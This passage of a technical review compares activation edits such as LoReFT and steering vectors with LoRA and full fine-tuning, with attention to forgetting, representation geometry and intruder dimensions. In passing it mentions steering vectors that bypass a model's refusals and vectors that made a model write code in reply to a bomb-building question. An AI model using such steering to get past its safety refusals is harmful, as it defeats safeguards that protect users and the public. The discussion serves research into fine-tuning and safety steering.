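| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |

The vectors achieved most of the gain on every model. Part of that gain must have been easy, because two of the models scored near zero before training, which suggests that they rarely put their answers in the required box. LoRA usually narrowed the remaining gap to full fine-tuning without closing it, although Sinii and colleagues write that it "always bridges the remaining gap". On the three models where the vectors fell short, LoRA was still 1.1 to 2.4 points behind.

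They also tested models trained on GSM8K on the harder problems of the MATH dataset, where the vectors beat full fine-tuning on three of the four models by 1.9 to 7.9 points. When the models were trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, the vectors did worse than full fine-tuning on three of the four. Both datasets test math, so neither result shows whether the models kept their other abilities.

In the LoReFT ablation described earlier, reducing the edit to a fixed vector lowered performance by about ten points. That experiment differed in using supervised training and in editing only prompt tokens, and either difference could explain why fixed vectors did so much better here.

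Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training more directly in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They used diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They took models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, froze the original versions, and fitted vectors that made the originals' predictions match those of the improved models. The vectors were the same for every prompt and every token.

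On six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gains from LoRA training. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters and the LoRA had 18.8 million. A LoRA with as few parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage in the image models where the researchers compared the two. When they trained vectors from zero with reinforcement learning, the gains were slightly larger than those from LoRA training, at 104% of them for human preference and 105% for writing legible text.

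Supervised training gave a different result. To teach a model to draw a person who wasn't in its training data, developers usually fine-tune it on a few pictures of that person. For six fictional people, fixed vectors recovered only 68–83% of what LoRA had learned about their appearance, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards things it can already compute. Adding new content seems to require an edit that varies with its input.

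One vector can help Stable Diffusion write different words for different prompts because the frozen attention layers turn a constant shift in the text tokens into a different change for each image. Most of the effect passes through the text tokens. When the image tokens attended to the text tokens' unedited keys and values, only 20.5% of the gain in legible text remained.

The vectors also reproduced unwanted effects. Reinforcement learning for human preference had made images less colourful and less varied. On a measure of variety among images from the same prompt, the LoRA-trained model and the frozen model with vectors both scored 52% of the original model's value. Some copying of faults was likely because the vectors were fitted to imitate the trained model. Still, a model can lose this much variety even when its weights are frozen and the edit is constant.

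### Separating the causes of forgetting

If an activation edit and a weight change compute the same function, the model forgets the same amount with either one. Any difference in retention between LoReFT and LoRA must therefore come from the tokens and layers they act on, their rank, how far they move the hidden states, or the training signal, rather than from whether the trained parameters are called weights or interventions.

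*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports an apparent advantage of editing weights over steering activations. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then added the difference between the two weight changes to the original model. Before general abilities started to decline, this often controlled behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than activation steering did. However, as Meral and colleagues note, adding a weight difference changes the activations of each input differently. A fixed steering vector can't do that, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing weights.

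Matching two methods by direction wouldn't be enough either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a model perform a different task at each of four strengths. Two edits in the same subspace can therefore have completely different effects, and a retention test at one strength may not predict the result at another.

In a controlled experiment, researchers could first train a LoReFT edit that can be folded into a LoRA-style weight update, by applying it to the output of one matrix at every token, and measure its effect on general benchmarks. They could then limit the edit to prompt tokens, move it to the residual stream, or change its rank or strength, making one change at a time and keeping the training data the same. If the model kept more of its general abilities after one of these changes, they would know which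 property of LoReFT was responsible.

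## Whether an edit confined to a subspace leaves other abilities alone

The main argument that LoReFT should preserve a model's other abilities is geometric. A language model stores each concept along some direction of the hidden state. A rank-r edit changes the state along r directions and leaves the other few thousand unchanged, so it preserves whatever the model stores in them.

It follows from the algebra that LoReFT changes a representation along at most r directions at the token and layer it edits. It is less certain that this preserves the model's other abilities. Concepts might not line up with directions, later layers might mix the directions, and training might pick a subspace that the model needs for something else.

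### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden state. According to *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025), ReFT builds on this idea. Two kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. Linear probes, which classify a text using a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, can often tell whether the text has a certain property. Adding a vector for a property to the hidden state also often makes the model's answers show that property.

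Even if the hypothesis is true, the directions can't all be at right angles, because a model has more concepts to store than dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model working near its capacity fits extra features into the residual stream in almost orthogonal directions. For example, if three concepts in a two-dimensional state have directions 60 degrees apart, an edit along any line is perpendicular to at most one of them, so it disturbs at least two.

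The overlap is much smaller in a real hidden state. In 4,096 dimensions, a random edit's component along any particular concept's direction would typically be about 1/64 of the edit's length, so a short random edit would barely disturb most concepts. The geometric argument is strongest for random directions, but training selects directions that strongly affect the later layers, and the model probably uses many of those already.

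A behaviour may also depend on many directions. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes a search in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions. The search found hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that each made the model write code, even in reply to a question about building a bomb.

*The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, a comment on the post, considers whether all these vectors partly overlap a single "code" direction. They can't all overlap it much, because the squared cosines between one direction and a set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. No more than 11 of the vectors could have a cosine of 0.3 with it, and across 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most 0.035. A long vector could still push the state noticeably along the "code" direction while pointing almost entirely elsewhere.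 Whether or not this explains the vectors' effect, an edit nearly perpendicular to that direction can change whether the model writes code.

### Hewitt's two experiments

Hewitt disputes the hypothesis itself. He challenges two claims from a 2024 statement of it by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic: that a model combines features by adding their vectors, and that a longer vector means a more intense version of the same feature. Hewitt built a counterexample to each with widely used language models and ordinary steering goals, such as making an answer negative in tone.

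The four-task steering vector mentioned earlier is his counterexample to the claim about intensity. Adding α₁v to the hidden state steers the model towards the first task alone, adding α₂v steers it towards the second alone, and so on. Increasing the strength therefore changes which task the model is steered towards instead of intensifying one behaviour.

As a counterexample to the claim about addition, he trained v₁ to steer for one task and v₂ for another, so that v₁ + v₂ steers for a third task unrelated to both. He found all these vectors by gradient descent on an objective that makes the desired responses more likely and includes a KL penalty.

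A rank-1 LoReFT edit can set the value along its direction differently for each prompt. If the later layers respond to that direction as they did to Hewitt's four-task vector, that one direction is enough to switch between four behaviours, and the edit's low rank tells us little about how many of the model's abilities it can affect.

The experiment with sums is more relevant to retention. A LoReFT edit adds a vector to a hidden state that already contains information from the prompt. If v₁ is the edit and an ordinary prompt contributes a vector that acts like v₂, the model might do neither the new task nor the one in the prompt. Hewitt didn't test whether ordinary prompts ever produce such a vector.

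Both experiments show that these properties are possible, but not that they are common. Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange properties, whereas LoReFT is trained only to solve its task. One could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, and that vectors computed in other ways, such as by averaging hidden states, would behave more simply. Hewitt replies that averages are no more natural, and that trained vectors steer better while maintaining quality. In any case, the objection is weak for LoReFT, because its edits also come from gradient descent.

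A better reply is that linear methods work. Hewitt grants this for probes and additive steering, and accepts that some directions may be truly linear. He distinguishes the strong hypothesis that every feature has a linear representation from the weak one that only some do, and his experiments count against the strong one. The geometric argument for LoReFT depends on something close to the strong hypothesis, because the argument is supposed to cover all the model's other abilities, including those nobody has checked.

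Adding vectors often works as the hypothesis predicts. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), the vectors for changing a model's language and for bypassing its refusals were almost orthogonal, and adding them produced both effects. The vectors for language and conciseness were less orthogonal, and their sum worked less consistently. The researchers conjecture that the angle between two vectors predicts whether they combine well. Hewitt's sums are a reason to test this prediction in each case.

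Successful steering also doesn't establish that the vector represents the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which is no better than chance. This may be partly because the autoencoder's features don't necessarily match the concepts either. A vector that steers successfully may still harm the model's other abilities. The post *a sober look at steering vectors for llms* reports that steering vectors tend to degrade performance, often severely, and that many studies don't measure this.

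### How later layers mix the directions

Before a layer uses a hidden state, it usually rescales the state to a standard length. This step alone lets an edit along one direction affect all the others. For example, the state (3, 4) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an edit changes only the first number, giving (7.5, 4), the length becomes 8.5 and the rescaled state is (0.88, 0.47). The second number that the next layer receives has fallen from 0.8 to 0.47, even though the edit didn't change that number in the residual stream.

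Attention spreads the change to tokens that LoReFT never edits. Suppose a generated token gives two prompt tokens equal scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. An edit to one of them changes its key and raises its score by 2. Since the weights must add up to one, they become 0.88 and 0.12, and much less of the unedited token's information reaches the answer, even though that information is intact.

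*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) treats this rerouting as a removable side effect. Its method, SKOP, deletes the part of a steering vector that draws attention away from the tokens the model should focus on. This part accounts for only a small fraction of the vector's length, and the remaining vector keeps more than 95% of the steering effect. The result suggests that the useful part of an edit can be separate from a harmful part, and that even a small edit can do harm, since a small component can cause the rerouting.

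*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering methods that restore the hidden state's original length after an edit with methods that don't. Restoring the length doesn't solve the rescaling problem. It would turn (7.5, 4) into about (4.4, 2.4), but the next layer would receive exactly the same rescaled state as it would without this step, and the second number would now shrink in the residual stream too. An edit that changes the state's direction usually can't preserve both its length and its values outside the edited subspace.

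### CoRe's bound

Even if later layers processed every direction separately, other tasks could still depend on the r edited directions, and LoReFT's loss doesn't penalize editing directions that other tasks use.

Luo and colleagues base their expectation of limited drift in CoRe on a bound. Write z for Wh + b − Rh, the list of r changes. The edit is Rᵀz, and its length satisfies

‖Rᵀz‖ ≤ σ_max(Rᵀ) ‖z‖

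where σ_max(Rᵀ) is the most that Rᵀ can stretch any vector. If R has orthonormal rows, σ_max is 1 and the edit is no longer than z.

The two lengths are then always equal, so the inequality only expresses the edit's length in different coordinates and does not limit z.

The objective that Luo and colleagues give for CoRe can even call for a long edit. For an image with representation e and a target representation e_s, it is

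‖e_s − Φ(e)‖² + ‖RᵀR − I‖²

The second term is smallest when the rows of R are orthonormal, though it can't reach zero when r is smaller than d. For a given R with orthonormal rows, the first term is smallest when We + b = Re_s. The length of the best edit then equals the distance between e and e_s within the subspace. Neither term uses images from outside the task.

Limiting the size of the edit would need an extra rule, such as shrinking z whenever its length exceeds a chosen maximum c. This would limit how far any hidden state moves at the edited layer, but a short edit in a sensitive direction could still do damage.

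### Measuring distortion

Huang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that forgetting goes together with changes in geometry. They ran the prompts from their general tests through the original and fine-tuned models and recorded the activations at several places inside. At each place, every prompt gives one point in a high-dimensional space. If training merely rotates the whole cloud of points, all the distances and angles between prompts stay the same. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for changes that no rotation can explain, using three measures:

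- The Procrustes residual is the mismatch that remains after rotating the new cloud to fit the old one as closely as possible, relative to the size of the old cloud.
- Gram distortion is the change in the cosine similarities between pairs of prompts.
- CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the dot products between prompts before and after training. It is 1 if the arrangement is the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and lower otherwise.

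Suppose four prompts have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating all four by 90 degrees leaves the Procrustes residual at 0 and CKA at 1. But a rank-1 LoReFT edit with R = (0, 1), W = 0 and b = 0 sets the second coordinate to zero, so the last two prompts now have the same state. The Procrustes residual rises to 0.71 and CKA falls to 0.71.

Forgetting is the drop in the general score, in points. Across 20 fine-tuned models, with measurements at eight places in the network, forgetting correlated at 0.71 with the Procrustes residual, 0.49 with Gram distortion and −0.76 with CKA. The table gives each method's averages at one representative place.

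| Method | Procrustes residual | Gram distortion | CKA | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.243 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.248 | 0.865 | 16.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.250 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.866 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

PiSSA and MiLoRA are versions of LoRA that start training from the strongest and weakest components of the weight matrices, respectively. PiSSA is so extreme that it may account for much of the pattern. When Huang and colleagues correlated ranks instead of values, which reduces the influence of outliers, the correlation for the Procrustes residual fell to 0.57, while CKA's weakened less, to −0.71. LoRA, MiLoRA and full fine-tuning are too similar for these measures to rank them correctly, but the table clearly shows that OFT distorted the geometry least and caused the least forgetting.

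None of this proves that distortion causes forgetting, and Huang and colleagues present the measures as diagnostics. Switching to a different way of answering might itself rearrange a model's hidden states.

The Procrustes residual and CKA also ignore a shift of the whole cloud of states, which matters for anyone applying them to ReFT. A fixed steering vector shifts every state by the same amount, so both measures would show perfect preservation at the layer where it acts. This would be true even of Bao and colleagues' every-token vectors, which nearly wiped out performance on GSM8K. A researcher would have to measure later layers, where the shift has affected rescaling and attention.

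Representations can also survive while the behaviour that depends on them disappears. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied training on a narrower range of data than the model had seen before. The model's outputs changed quickly, but its representations drifted slowly and disappeared only after much longer training. Intact representations early in training therefore do not guarantee that the model still uses an ability.

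Keeping tasks in separate subspaces isn't a reliable safeguard either. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, measured the smallest angle θ between the gradient subspaces of successive LoRA tasks and proposed the rule

forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

When α is positive, as in Steele's experiments, forgetting is greatest when the subspaces are perpendicular, which is the opposite of what the geometric argument implies. Steele suggests that tasks whose subspaces are at wide angles also differ more from one another, which makes the earlier tasks easier to forget.

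The rule fitted artificial tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, but did poorly on real images, where the simple correlation between pairs of tasks was −0.51 and became positive (0.53) only in a layer-by-layer analysis. A version of LoRA that forces tasks into orthogonal subspaces didn't forget significantly less than ordinary LoRA, whose subspaces were already about 60 degrees apart.

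### Intruder dimensions

A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into simple components. Each component measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called a singular value, and produces an output along another direction. Both directions are called singular vectors. The components with the largest singular values have the most influence on the matrix's output.

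Shuttleworth and colleagues compared these components before and after fine-tuning. In matrices trained with LoRA, they found what they call intruder dimensions, which are strong new singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones. A singular vector of the trained matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

An intruder can be a new combination of the original vectors, so it need not lie outside their span. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular vectors has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

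Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix. LoRA-trained Llama 2 models had them at ranks up to at least 256, but a maths model trained at rank 2,048 had none. To test whether intruders do harm, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the intruders' singular values after training. This substantially lowered the model's loss on pretraining-style text and barely changed its accuracy on the new task. Shrinking other singular vectors didn't have this benefit.

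This result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the geometry directly and some of the lost ability came back. But intruder dimensions can't explain forgetting in general. Full fine-tuning creates hardly any of them, yet it caused more forgetting than LoRA in most of the study's comparisons.

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives a rule for how strong a LoRA update must be before an intruder appears. The rule predicted the measured threshold to within a factor of two on 82% of layers. Among changes of equal size, the forgetting came from layers that had crossed the threshold. Limiting updates according to the rule reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without harming performance on the new task.

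LoReFT doesn't change any weight matrix, so strictly speaking it can't create an intruder. But folding a LoReFT edit into a matrix V can. Suppose R has a single row that resembles none of V's singular vectors. If the edit is strong enough, the combined matrix has a new leading singular vector close to that row, which is an intruder. LoReFT's usual edits can't be folded in as simply, but freezing the weights doesn't prevent them from making a new direction similarly dominant.

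### VeFA

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, tried to rule out intruders by design. VeFA (vector-based feature space adaptation) multiplies each number entering a frozen matrix W₀ by its own trained factor, 1 + λ. The effective matrix is

W₀(I + Λ)

where Λ is a diagonal matrix containing the λ values. Whatever these values are, the output stays in the column space of W₀, the set of outputs that W₀ could already produce. Wang and colleagues define an intruder as a direction almost entirely outside the main part of this space, so VeFA has none. Under Shuttleworth and colleagues' definition it still could, because rescaling the inputs can create new mixtures of the old output directions.

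Their theory treats the model as a linear regression. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the expected loss on the pretraining data rises by

Tr(ΔΣΔᵀ)

where Σ describes how the pretraining inputs vary. This increase splits into a part from changes inside the column space and a part from changes outside it. With VeFA, the outside part is zero. The inside part is limited by the square of the largest λ, which is again a learned quantity, though this time the developer can cap it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept each λ between −2 and 2. That is a loose limit, since it lets training triple a feature or reverse its sign.

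Researchers compared VeFA with rank-2 LoRA by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on one of seven image datasets at a time and testing it on the others. With 16 training images per class, average accuracy on the trained datasets was 89.5% for VeFA and 88.3% for LoRA. On the other datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 points with VeFA and 4.5 with LoRA. VeFA therefore preserved more accuracy on the other datasets without learning less on the trained ones. Satellite images accounted for much of LoRA's average loss, with a drop of 14.1 points, compared with 2.3 for VeFA.

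The language results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues merged RoBERTa adapters trained on several classification tasks and tested the merged model on a task whose adapter they had left out. On RoBERTa-base, VeFA improved on the original model by an average of 18.8 points and LoRA by 4.0. This test measures how well adapters combine and transfer more than whether the model has kept its old abilities. On the trained tasks, VeFA averaged 85.2 and LoRA 86.7. They also trained GPT-2 to write descriptions from data, but tested it only on that task.

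Researchers tested whether intruder dimensions were responsible by removing the part of each LoRA update that lay outside the main column space. This often recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy on other tasks. VeFA also trains far fewer parameters than LoRA and can only rescale existing features, so avoiding intruder dimensions may not be its only advantage.

LoReFT passes the same column-space test for every matrix that receives an edited state, because a frozen matrix can only produce outputs in its own column space, whatever its input. The edit that made LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* also passes. The later matrices' outputs can therefore be completely different after an edit even though they stay in the same column spaces.

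### Adding protection to the training loss

A version of LoReFT designed to protect other abilities would need some text unrelated to the new task. The simplest addition to the loss would be

loss = task loss + β × D

where D measures how much the edit changes the model on the unrelated text, and β sets how much this matters. To protect geometry in Huang and colleagues' sense, D could be the squared change in cosine similarity between the hidden states of each pair of unrelated prompts. The developer should compute it in layers well above the edit, because the edited layer itself doesn't yet show the effects of rescaling and attention.

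Related methods protect the weights. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty for rotating the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices. On Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on maths, the penalty balanced performance on the trained task and other tests better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and better preserved the geometry of the hidden states. KeepLoRA, one of the methods in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, keeps updates away from the strongest directions altogether. After maths training on Qwen, it retained more general ability than rank-8 LoRA but gained less in maths. On Llama, it lowered the maths score by 12.4 points.

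*AlphaSteer* (2025) comes closest to addressing this question for edits to hidden states. It trains an edit that is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests without affecting harmless ones. The researchers collect the hidden states of many harmless prompts and find the directions along which these states have almost no component. They then make the edit depend only on those directions, so it nearly vanishes for harmless prompts.

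The same constraint could be applied to LoReFT. In the equivalent formula without the subtraction, h + Rᵀ(W′h + b), a developer could drop the constant b and replace W′h with W′Ph, where P keeps only the directions that ordinary prompts hardly use. For example, if ordinary states all looked like (x, y, 0), the edit could depend only on the third number, so it would change (1, 2, 3) but not (1, 2, 0). This constraint limits which parts of the state the edit depends on, whereas low rank limits the directions in which it can change the state. It would protect only prompts that resemble the sample used to choose P, and it would not protect an old skill when a request also called for the new one.

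Some methods instead protect specific skills or behaviors. CS-ReFT, which Hill mentions, is meant to limit interference between skills. RefusalGuard protects refusals, and the KL penalty that Hossen and colleagues use in CRAFT protects tasks the model learned earlier.

A KL penalty against the original model's predictions on unrelated text would protect general abilities more directly, and it wouldn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis. Even if an edit had different effects at different strengths, as Hewitt's vector does, the penalty would register any change in the predictions on that text, without anyone needing to know which directions caused it.
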